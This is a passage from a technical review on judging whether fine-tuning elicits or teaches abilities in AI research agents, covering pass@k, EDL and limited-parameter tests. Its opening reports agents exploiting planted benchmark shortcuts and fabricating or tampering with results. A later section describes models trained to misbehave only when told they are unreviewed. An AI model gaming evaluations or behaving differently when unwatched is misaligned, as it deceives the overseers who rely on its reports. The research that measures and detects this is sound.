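Here *x* is the list of features, β holds their weights, and *b* is an amount specific to the source. The features and the source each account for 40% of the variation in *y*, and noise accounts for the rest. An agent that learns only from the features has a typical error of at least √0.6, or 0.77 standard deviations of *y*. If it averages the source's four training values instead, the error falls to about √(0.2 + 0.05), or 0.5. The hidden test contains only new sources, which have no training values to average.

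In a second task, the public test includes near-copies of training rows. The third task has random labels, so no method can do better than chance on new data, but an agent can still fit the public labels.

Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents 180 times each, apart from two missing runs. Two language models with access to the scores on both test sets judged whether each final solution exploited a shortcut. They judged that 57.1% of the runs did. The rate was 82.5% on the task with shared sources, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with random labels. Across agents, it ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's low rate is partly misleading, because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments.

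The overall rate probably overstates how often the agents knowingly broke rules. In half of the runs, the instructions were to get the best score and didn't specify whether a solution should work on new sources. Averaging a source's training values is a reasonable response to those instructions, and the ban on using test labels doesn't cover it.

The other half of the runs are better evidence, because the prompt told agents not to rely on leaks, duplicates or overlapping sources. The rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. GPT-5.4 improved most, from 62.2% to 37.8%. Asking agents to judge the validity of every experiment didn't reliably help either.

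The judges agreed with each other in 93.6% of cases. A third model, from a different family than any of the tested agents, gave a similar overall rate of 59.5%. Agreement with people was lower, at 19 of 25 clear cases, but Prasad and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult runs for that comparison.

Their wider classification of exploits covers more than these three tasks. The table adds a way to check for each type.

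| What the exploit affects | Examples | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of experiments | Reporting only the runs that went well | Repeat the final method several times |
| The separation of training and test data | Using leaked answers, or fitting the test through repeated scoring | Score the method once on new, hidden data |
| The scoring | Changing the scoring program, or exploiting the preferences of a model that grades the work | Use an untouched copy of the program and a different judge |
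| The record of the work | Inventing results or falsifying where they came from | Compare the report with logs that the agent can't edit |

BaitBench tested models as their developers had released them, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning on research tasks makes exploits more common. It found that the same agent sometimes takes a shortcut and sometimes doesn't. Reinforcement learning can make the shortcut more common by rewarding the attempts that take it.

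An evaluator could measure the effect of fine-tuning by giving the model tasks with planted shortcuts before and after training. If training raised the public score by 15 points but the hidden score by only 4, the other 11 points would reflect a better fit to the public test. The evaluator would have to keep these tasks out of the training data, or the model could learn to avoid the planted shortcuts while still using others.

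## Whether the untrained model could already do the task

An evaluator can test for elicitation directly by running the starting model on the same task many times, without fine-tuning, and checking whether it ever succeeds. A genuine success would mean that the model could already do the task and that training made success more likely. A long series of failures is harder to interpret, because the next attempt might have worked.

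### Repeated sampling

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001. A thousand attempts then have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one success. If each attempt at a research task takes eight hours, a thousand attempts take 8,000 hours, or about eleven months on one machine. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 3,000 attempts, or 24,000 hours.

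Most evaluations of research agents give the untrained model only a few attempts. Qwen3-4B, for example, failed all three of its attempts at the Breakout task before its training. A model that succeeds 40% of the time would fail all three attempts in 22% of cases, so Qwen3-4B's score of zero is very weak evidence that it couldn't do the task.

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know *p*, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, use a standard estimate that avoids this. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts succeeded, then:

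pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The formula gives the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the records include a success. For example, with one success in 64 attempts, the estimate for *k* = 8 is 12.5%.

Plotting pass@k against *k* for the starting model and the fine-tuned model helps distinguish elicitation from teaching better than a single score does. Suppose the fine-tuned model succeeds on half of its attempts at every task and the starting model on 1%. With one attempt per task, the scores are 50% and 1%. With 256 attempts, they are nearly 100% and about 92%. Curves that converge like this are a sign of elicitation. Teaching would be more plausible if the starting model's curve had stayed near zero.

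Scores from different numbers of attempts aren't comparable. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at software tasks solved 48.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and 74.0% with ten. Claude scored 62.3% with one attempt. The fine-tuned model's 74.0% doesn't show that it is better than Claude, which might also have done much better with ten attempts.

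The success also has to be genuine. In a Kaggle contest, one attempt in a thousand may reach a medal because of a lucky random seed or a leaked label, so the evaluator should rerun the winning program and read the attempt's transcript. Even a genuine success doesn't mean the model is useful in practice, because pass@k relies on the grader to find the one good attempt, and an ordinary user would have to pick it out from 999 bad ones.

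### Cheaper tests for long tasks

Most evaluators cannot afford thousands of eight-hour attempts at a task. One alternative is to split the task into steps and test each separately. A model that completes each of ten steps half the time, independently, completes them all with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If each step takes 48 minutes, 20 attempts at every step take 160 hours, compared with 8,000 hours for 1,000 attempts at the whole task.

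But the multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent, and in research they often aren't. A mistake in preparing the data can ruin every later experiment, though a good agent may notice the mistake and go back to fix it. Dividing up the work also reveals part of the solution, because the agent no longer has to decide what to do next.

A model may be able to do each step of a task but not link them, and testing the steps separately would not show this. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve chains of small algebra problems, using each answer in the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped a lot if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but otherwise brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

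In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) are more optimistic. Their models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and reinforcement learning alone enabled them to solve problems with more numbers and with new arrangements of the calculation. But some arrangements remained difficult. Both studies also used short puzzles, so we can't safely assume from either result that a research agent with all the separate skills can complete a project.

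Another substitute is partial credit, which can show how close failed runs came to passing. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 failed runs by a starting model on a benchmark of long coding tasks. The median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested change, so reinforcement learning probably had fairly little to add on many of the tasks. This isn't proof, because the last few tests may require a skill the model lacks.

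Evaluators can also shrink the task. The small synthetic contests in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* run in seconds and still separated strong models from weak ones. In paired comparisons on 64 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won about 93% of the time and GPT-4o-mini about 26%. However, a contest with 100 examples can't test whether an agent would manage a long training run or divide a day of computing time sensibly.

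Predicting programs' results takes less compute than running them, but an evaluator who relies on predictions can easily miss a rare success. According to *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a language model used this way correctly predicts which of two programs is better for about 60% of pairs. Suppose an evaluator uses such predictions to run a knockout tournament among 1,024 programs, one of which is good. The good program has to win ten comparisons. If it has a 60% chance of winning each one, it has about a 0.6% chance of winning the tournament.

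### Accessible support

Every language model gives some probability to almost any sequence of words, so with unlimited attempts even a very weak model would eventually write a prize-winning program. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore ask what a model can produce in practice. A model's *accessible support* is the set of behaviours it can reach with a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Elicitation changes how likely the behaviours in this set are, while what they call creation, which includes teaching, adds behaviours to the set.

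Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Li and Liu give the ideal result of such training:

q*(*y*|*x*) ∝ p₀(*y*|*x*) exp(*R*(*x*, *y*)/β)

Here *x* is the task, *y* is one possible attempt, and *R* is its reward. The starting model produces the attempt with probability p₀, and the trained model with probability q*. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

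For example, suppose the starting model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a success earns a reward of 1, and a failure earns 0. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the weight of a success by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Successes then have a weight of 0.001 × 22,026 ≈ 22, against 0.999 for failures, so the trained model succeeds about 96% of the time. With β = 0.2, it succeeds only about 13% of the time. Reweighting alone can therefore raise a benchmark score from 0.1% to 96%. But if the starting model succeeded once in a billion attempts, the trained model would still succeed only about twice in 100,000 with β = 0.1.

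The formula gives the best possible result, which real training may not reach. If the model makes attempts in groups of eight and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of the groups contain no success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model learns nothing from the rewards in such a group, because no attempt scores above the average.

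Li and Liu describe four regimes. The examples in the table apply them to research agents.

| Regime | What the starting model can do | Example | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | It often succeeds in ordinary use | Saving predictions in the requested format | Make a common behaviour more reliable |
| Tail reweighting | It succeeds rarely, but often enough to find with many attempts | Choosing an unusual method that wins a contest once in 500 attempts | Make a rare behaviour common |
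| Barrier-crossing discovery | It would have to get through a series of unlikely steps | Building a simulator, correcting it and using it to design an experiment | Help the model through the steps with search, tools or rewards for partial progress |
| Unsupported | It has no practical chance of success | Using undocumented software that appeared after its original training | Supply new information |

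Whether training counts as tail reweighting or barrier-crossing can depend on the untrained model's success rate on each step. If a task has ten steps and the model succeeds at each one 50% of the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts, which a well-funded evaluator could detect. At 10% per step, it completes the task once in ten billion attempts, which is too rare for any evaluator to detect.

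Accessible support also depends on the sampling budget. If a behaviour has a probability of 0.001 per attempt, an evaluator who makes ten attempts has only about a 1% chance of seeing it, so it is practically out of reach. An evaluator who makes 3,000 attempts would probably see it. Li and Liu accept this and offer accessible support as a way of thinking about the problem, without a single method of measuring it. An evaluator who claims that training created an ability should therefore state the sampling budget, and in a safety assessment it should be one that a thief or a large developer could afford.

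For agents, the budget also includes the length of each attempt. Zhai and colleagues give the example of asking for the nationality of a film's director. An agent that can search only once per attempt can find the director's name but can't then look up the nationality, however many attempts it gets. They therefore measure pass@(*k*, *T*), the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts with up to *T* rounds of interaction each. Similarly, a research agent could fail a task in a thousand one-hour attempts but be able to do it in a single 24-hour attempt.

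### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can do or only makes its existing successes more frequent. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared starting models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The comparison mostly used mathematics and programming problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

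The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts rose. With 128 attempts per problem on one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. The model had become more reliable on some problems but had stopped solving others that it used to solve occasionally.

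Lucky guesses could explain some of the starting models' successes, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one benchmark, the starting model solved 25 of these problems, with valid reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guessed program is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

This is strong evidence about the models Yue and colleagues tested, but it may not apply to research agents. Those models wrote a single answer to each problem, while an agent can run an experiment and change its plan. Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of such interaction may explain their result. Other work, including *ProRL* (2025), reports that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can produce new abilities.

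Zhai and colleagues studied this question in agents that search for information. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, either with reinforcement learning or by having it imitate worked solutions to the same questions. Each model made 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions that required two linked searches.

| Model | One attempt | Questions solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
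| Starting model | 36.3% | 77 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 81 |
| Imitation | Not compared here | 73 |

The model trained by reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the untrained model with one attempt per question and better with 64, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training extended the agent's abilities. But the trained model solved only five questions that the untrained model missed, and missed one that the untrained model solved. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. On 100 questions with two unrelated searches, the trained model also gained five and lost one. Combined, it gained ten and lost two, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, so training probably did help somewhat.

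Even a real improvement wouldn't prove that the abilities were new. If the starting model had a 1% chance of answering a question on each attempt, it would fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also found that the training mainly shifted the agent towards strategies the starting model already used, and that both models stopped benefiting from extra searches after about two rounds. By Li and Liu's definition, these findings look more like tail reweighting than creation.

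Cai, Fang and colleagues report a larger change on mathematics problems. They had a model attempt each problem 256 times to find the ones it rarely or never solved. Then they fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to a few of these problems and continued with reinforcement learning, repeating the whole process three times. Average pass@256 across five starting models rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

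Each round used only 20 teacher-solved problems, so the result suggests that a little help from a teacher can make reinforcement learning much more effective. But it isn't evidence that reinforcement learning produced the new abilities by itself. The teacher's solutions may have contained methods that the starting model didn't know, and the later training may have made the model use those methods reliably.

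None of these experiments involved research tasks that take hours, but they give evaluators a reason to test the starting model with many attempts even after a successful training run. If training narrowed the range of tasks the model can solve, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned score alone would underestimate what someone could achieve with the starting model.

### Learning from a teacher or from experiments

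Imitating a stronger teacher can give a model knowledge it never had. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a version trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The trained version did better at every number of attempts, and the starting model showed no sign of catching up. Imitation doesn't always help, and Zhai and colleagues' agent solved fewer questions after it. But when imitation does help, the new ability may have come from the teacher.

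This is a serious problem for interpreting Cai, Saeidi and Behl's results with Qwen3-4B. The student imitated only the better of up to 256 attempts that GPT-5 made at each task, including successes on tasks that GPT-5 solved only some of the time. Using Qwen3-32B as the teacher didn't fully remove GPT-5's influence, because GPT-5 had written the tasks and their starting programs.

Removing the teacher's reasoning from the examples wouldn't solve the problem. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) trained models of 4 and 32 billion parameters on a teacher's actions alone. The students still learned the teacher's way of handling long tasks and carried it out with their own reasoning. If a teacher always checks for duplicated data before training a model, a student can learn to do the same without seeing the teacher explain why.

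A model rewarded for its own executed attempts can't pick up a teacher's methods in this way, because it has to produce each attempt itself. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), an agent learned by solving problems it found in existing code, without problem descriptions or tests written by people. It improved steadily on two software benchmarks and did better than an agent trained with human-written descriptions and tests.

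However, running experiments still provides information. Suppose a model usually picks a neural network for small tables of data, and repeated experiments show that decision trees score higher. After training, it picks decision trees. It already knew how to use them and would sometimes have chosen them given enough attempts, so the gain would count as elicitation under a pass@k test. But it learned from the experiments when to choose them, which could also help on new tasks.

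Li and Liu recommend comparing reinforcement learning with imitation of examples selected by a reward or a checking program. The comparison is fairer if both methods use the same attempts by the starting model, because a gain from imitating the successful ones then can't be due to a stronger teacher.

Running thousands of attempts is expensive, which makes a teacher's ready-made solutions attractive. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this cost by using a frozen copy of the starting model, called the *world model*, to predict each program's result. This suits an evaluator interested in elicitation better than a stronger teacher would, because the predictions draw only on what the starting model can work out from the task and the code.

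The copy also makes the starting model's mistakes. If it wrongly predicts that large neural networks will win every contest, training on its predictions will make the agent choose them more often. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on the remaining error that includes a term for this bias, and more training doesn't reduce that term. They also mix in real runs, which make the rewards more accurate but mean that the agent learns from experiments as well as from its own predictions.

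An evaluator could separate these two sources by training one copy of the agent on predictions alone and another on both predictions and real results. If predictions alone produced most of the gain, the starting model probably already knew enough to judge which programs were good. If the gain appeared only with real results, the agent may have learned something new from the experiments, or the results may only have corrected misleading rewards. Testing both agents on held-out tasks would show whether the improvement extended beyond the programs they had tried.

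Some world models still have the problem of the stronger teacher. If GPT-5 predicted the results for Qwen3-4B, the smaller model would earn higher rewards for programs that GPT-5 expected to work, and would learn some of GPT-5's judgement. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* instead trains a separate model on real runs to choose the better program. The evaluator would then need to know who wrote the programs in those runs, because the predictor could also learn from a stronger model's programs which methods work.

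## How much the training had to supply

Repeated sampling and pass@k take many attempts and can still miss a rare ability. An evaluator can also test how little training a model needs to succeed at a task it previously failed. If five examples are enough, they probably didn't teach the model the whole skill, because they couldn't contain it. The training is more likely to have taught the skill if the model needs 50,000 examples.

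Researchers have measured how much the training had to supply by counting the parameters it changes and the bits of information the model learns from the examples.

### Training a handful of parameters

A language model's parameters are the numbers that determine its output. Full fine-tuning can adjust all of them, often billions. In the experiments of *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), the training adjusted only a few parameters, chosen at random. The researchers then measured how much of the gain from full fine-tuning this recovered:

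gap recovered = (score with few parameters trained − untrained score) / (score after full fine-tuning − untrained score)

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a model's score before fine-tuning and its score after full fine-tuning. For example, if those scores are 20% and 60%, a score of 40% recovers half of the gap. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95%. The share recovered followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters grew. This pattern held across several kinds of task and across model sizes and families.

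Choosing the parameters at random matters because a search for the best ones could itself give the model information. The choice of 50 parameters out of a billion can encode nearly 1,300 bits, more than the 800 bits the parameters themselves hold at 16 bits each.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with reinforcement learning. They raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers. Each number sets the size of a fixed change to many weights at once:

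W′ = W + UΣ(*v*₁P₁ + … + *v*ᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Here W is one of the model's tables of weights. U, Σ and V are fixed tables computed from W, and the P's are fixed random tables. Training adjusts only the *v*'s, which several layers can share. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as five short words of text. That is far too little to store a course in mathematics, so most of what the model needed must already have been in its weights.

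Some of the 15-point gain may still be due to format. In Morris and colleagues' second set of results, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and only 91.8% after training 13 parameters. The 88.2% comes from another group's tests, so the prompt or the scoring probably differed. If it is the better estimate of what the model could already do, most of the 15-point gain came from adapting to the conditions of the test. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning, so training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

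The number of parameters needed also depends on the training method. When Morris and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, 13 parameters brought the model to only 83% on GSM8K and 120 brought it to 84%. It worked best with at least a million parameters. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning makes the model store every detail of an example, relevant or not, while the reward in reinforcement learning depends only on whether the answer is right. Reinforcement learning got most of the gain by training just 26 bytes of parameters, so an evaluator who had tried only supervised fine-tuning might have overestimated how much the model had to learn.

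### Excess description length

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures the information a model takes from its training examples. Suppose an evaluator wants to send a colleague the answers to some training questions, and the colleague already has the questions and an identical copy of the starting model. The evaluator can use the model's predictions to compress the answers. An answer to which the model gives probability *q* takes −log₂ *q* bits to send, so one with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits.

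After each answer, both people train their copies on it in the same way, so later answers may take fewer bits. The evaluator adds up the bits for all the answers, then subtracts what the same number of new answers would cost under the final model. The difference is the *excess description length*, or EDL:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *n*·L_test(θ*)

The sum runs over the *n* training examples and counts only the first pass through them, even if the training repeats them. For each question *x*ᵢ, ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode the answer *y*ᵢ under θᵢ₋₁, the model just before training on that example. L_test(θ*) is the average number of bits needed to encode an answer to a new question under the final model θ*.

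As a check, suppose each answer is a random choice from four options. Encoding an answer takes two bits before the training, and encoding the answer to a new question still takes two bits afterwards. A hundred answers then give 200 − 100 × 2 = 0 bits of EDL. The model may have memorized all of them, but that doesn't help it with new questions.

Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show how elicitation and teaching should differ. In one, a model already knows eight ways of responding and only has to find out which one the task requires. Each would give a different answer to the first question, so the first answer takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode and shows the model which way is required. Later answers need no more bits, so EDL stays at 3 bits however many examples follow.

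In another, the model has to learn *K* separate facts, and each example involves one of them at random. An answer costs Δ extra bits if the model hasn't seen that fact before. After *n* examples:

EDL ≈ *K*Δ[1 − (1 + *n*/*K*)e^(−*n*/*K*)]

With 100 facts and 5 bits per unknown fact, the two models compare as follows.

| Training examples | Choosing among eight known responses: EDL per example | Learning 100 facts: total EDL | Learning 100 facts: EDL per example |
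|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 bits | 2.3 bits | 0.23 bits |
| 100 | 0.03 bits | 132 bits | 1.32 bits |
| 180 | 0.02 bits | 269 bits | 1.49 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.003 bits | 500 bits | 0.50 bits |

The first ten facts contribute little because the model still can't answer most new questions. The answers for those ten facts take about 48 bits to send, and ten new answers would still take about 45. As the model learns more of the facts, each example helps with a larger share of future questions, until most examples only repeat facts it has already learned.

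In elicitation, EDL per example falls as the training set grows, and total EDL is small relative to the improvement in performance. In teaching, EDL per example can rise before it falls, and the total is large. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports this kind of difference in real models, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. In many cases, a few bits from a single example elicited much of a model's best performance. Teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

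The most convincing evidence comes from changing what a model knows beforehand. Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, then measured how it learned a task that required that skill. The task changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern, and the information needed to learn it fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. The researchers knew the model had the skill because they had taught it, much as researchers who build password-locked models (2024) know which ability their models hide.

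Donoway and colleagues also report that small adapters can handle less information in elicitation than in teaching. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that evaluators train in place of the whole model. In elicitation, adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter, compared with more than 1 bit in teaching. The researchers consider the reason for these limits an open question.

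### When a small amount of training is misleading

Models also learn formats quickly, so learning a format can produce the same pattern as elicitation. Suppose a model must choose among four options and write its answer in an unfamiliar layout. The layout takes 20 bits to encode at first and 2 fewer after each example, so it takes none after ten. The choice always takes 2 bits, because the model never gets better than guessing.

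After 100 examples, encoding the layout has taken 20 + 18 + … + 2 = 110 bits, and encoding the choices has taken 200. The final model would need 200 bits to encode 100 new answers, so EDL is 110 bits, or 1.1 per example. After 1,000 examples, it is 0.11 per example. An evaluator who starts measuring at ten examples will see a small total EDL and a steady fall in EDL per example, although the model has not become any better at answering the questions.

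Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, which reduces EDL to zero in this example. But this doesn't exclude memorized solutions, so a gain that needed little from training is evidence of a general ability only if it also appears on tasks with a different format and content.

EDL also depends on the training procedure. If the evaluator sets the learning rate too low, the model learns slowly and each new answer takes many bits to encode for longer. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same procedure.

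A model can also get better at predicting examples without getting better at the task. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on just 29 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters made small gains or got worse, even though their predictions of held-out text improved. EDL could be positive for all three models, including the two that didn't clearly benefit.

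That result also fits the elicitation explanation for the largest model. Every model got the same 29 solutions, so the difference must come from what each model could do with them. As with Cai and colleagues' Qwen3 models, though, the largest model may just learn faster.

### Control models and control behaviours

There is no fixed number of parameters or bits below which a gain must be elicitation. A gain from a small amount of training is stronger evidence of elicitation if the same amount fails to produce an ability the model probably lacks.

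Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, build such comparisons into their method. They look for behaviours that a model shows only in unusual situations, using these steps:

1. Collect a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour.
2. Fine-tune the model on them, usually for 100 steps, while updating only a random fraction of the trainable parameters.
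3. Have another language model rate how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. Divide this rating by the rating after training all of those parameters.
4. Repeat with other fractions, and with control models or control behaviours.

A *control model* is a similar model that researchers believe lacks the behaviour. They use it to check whether the behaviour is easy for any model to learn. A *control behaviour* is one that the tested model probably isn't hiding. They use it to check whether this model learns everything quickly.

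Kane and colleagues first tried the method on five versions of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to misbehave (for example, by agreeing with faulty reasoning) only when told that nobody would review their answers. They compared each with a version trained to behave well in the same situation. Ten prompting attacks, each using 100 responses per model, couldn't distinguish the two versions. Training 5% of the parameters on 450 open examples of the bad behaviour distinguished them in all five pairs. When they trained too few parameters, neither version learned the behaviour, and when they trained too many, both did.

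A further test used Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express distress after several turns of conversation. Training 5% of an adapter's parameters was enough to make it express distress about as strongly as training the whole adapter. Reaching a similar level on two control behaviours, answering English questions in modern Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence, required training at least 25%.

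The 5% figure is doubtful. In a comparison with two control models, Kane and colleagues report that Gemma needed 15% to 25% of the adapter to match the distress that full training produced. It is more certain that Gemma learned to express distress more easily than the control models did, and more easily than it learned the control behaviours.

A similar test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B can be checked against a large, independent search by other researchers. That search had found prompts that made the model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter trained, the model reached 64% of its full-training rating for false claims about running code and zero for the other two behaviours.

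A need for more training doesn't prove that a model lacked an ability, because these experiments measure what models tend to do rather than what they can do. A hundred training steps could hardly teach Gemma Greek, so it must have known the language already, but it still needed at least 25% of the adapter to start answering English questions in Greek. Similarly, a research agent might know how to design a careful experiment but need a lot of training before it does so regularly.

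Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often their method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. They also tested it on seven models from an outside collection, but chose those models partly for their clear hidden behaviours. Donoway is a co-author, so this work isn't fully independent of the research on EDL.

### Placebo training

Another kind of control keeps the training procedure but removes the useful information from it. In reinforcement learning, an evaluator can do this by giving rewards at random. If the score still rises, that part of the gain didn't come from the information.

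Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that Qwen2.5-Math models could improve substantially on mathematics tests even when the rewards were random or wrong. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. They either rewarded answers at random, with a probability of 50%, or rewarded common wrong answers. Both methods noticeably raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but did little for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse.

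The prompt format is part of the explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse with the official chat template, the standard layout for conversations, than without it. Most of its apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it up to the level it could already reach without the template.

Wu and colleagues attribute the success of the false rewards mainly to contamination. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked how often the models reproduced the rest exactly.

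| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen reproduced the missing words of more than half the MATH-500 problems, which it could hardly have done unless it had seen them. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly, but only 2% of incomplete problems from LiveMathBench, a newly released set. This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500.

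To test whether memorization explained the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved performance. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged performance.

They conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's mathematical strength, caused the earlier gains. Contamination probably explains a good part of them, but the arithmetic test can't prove that it explains them all. The new problems are not only unfamiliar but also a different kind of task, since they are long calculations. A model may know several approaches to a competition problem, and even uninformative training might make it use a better one more often, but long calculations leave less room for this kind of improvement.

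*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues for a different explanation, that random rewards can change how widely the model spreads its probability among possible answers when the algorithm also limits the size of each update. The paper considers its training data uncontaminated because the datasets aren't among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. That makes contamination less likely to be the whole explanation, but a list of sources may not reveal every copy of a problem in a large collection of web text.

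*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the parts of the network that retrieve memorized answers after such training. For its tests, it chooses questions that the model got wrong before the training and right afterwards, and treats them as leaked. But better reasoning would produce the same change, so the number of such questions can't measure how much of the gain came from memory.

An evaluator can run a similar control for supervised fine-tuning by replacing the correct answers with the model's own. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a model labels the training data itself, using its earlier answers as examples for later ones and keeping the answers logically consistent. With about 2,000 training examples, fine-tuning on these labels recovered 91% to 99% of the gain from fine-tuning on correct labels, so the correct labels had supplied little that the model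 couldn't produce itself.

Correct labels had a larger advantage with about 30,000 examples. The post suggests that longer training probably teaches the model something new. Fine-tuning can therefore either elicit existing abilities or teach new ones, depending on how much of it the evaluator does, even with the same model and kind of task.

### How to apply these measures to research agents

Neither Donoway and colleagues' experiments with EDL nor Kane and colleagues' experiments with limited-parameter fine-tuning used research agents. *Bits That Count* covers multi-step reasoning, but that is still very different from a day of programming and experiments.

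An evaluator could start with Cai, Saeidi and Behl's study of Qwen3-4B, training copies of the model on 10, 100, 1,000 and all 17,000 of GPT-5's attempts and testing each copy on MLGym and MLAgentBench. If 100 attempts produced most of the gain on MLGym but none on MLAgentBench, the model would probably have learned the format. If they produced most of the gain on both benchmarks, elicitation would be a more likely explanation.

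Computing EDL would be harder, because an agent's transcript is long and most of it isn't about research decisions. Suppose the student initially needs 0.05 extra bits per token (a word or part of one) to encode GPT-5's writing style. A 10,000-token attempt then needs 500 extra bits for style alone, while encoding the choice of one of eight equally likely training methods takes only 3 bits. EDL for the whole transcript would mostly measure how much the student had learned about GPT-5's style.

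The evaluator could score only the agent's choice of the next experiment, after rewriting each choice in a standard form. This would leave out the research skill involved in writing code and interpreting results. Control training would help make up for that omission.

| Control training | What it supplies | What a gain as large as the original would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that run and submit the supplied program unchanged | Commands and submission rules | The original gain was mostly format |
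| The starting model's own best attempts | Practice and selection, without a stronger teacher | The starting model already had most of the ability |
| Reinforcement learning with random rewards | Practice without information about quality | The rewards supplied little useful information |

The evaluator could compare these amounts with the number of examples and parameters the agent needs to learn a control skill, such as using a small programming tool invented for the test that no model has seen. If learning to choose better experiments took as much training as learning the invented tool, it would be hard to argue that the training had only brought out an existing habit.

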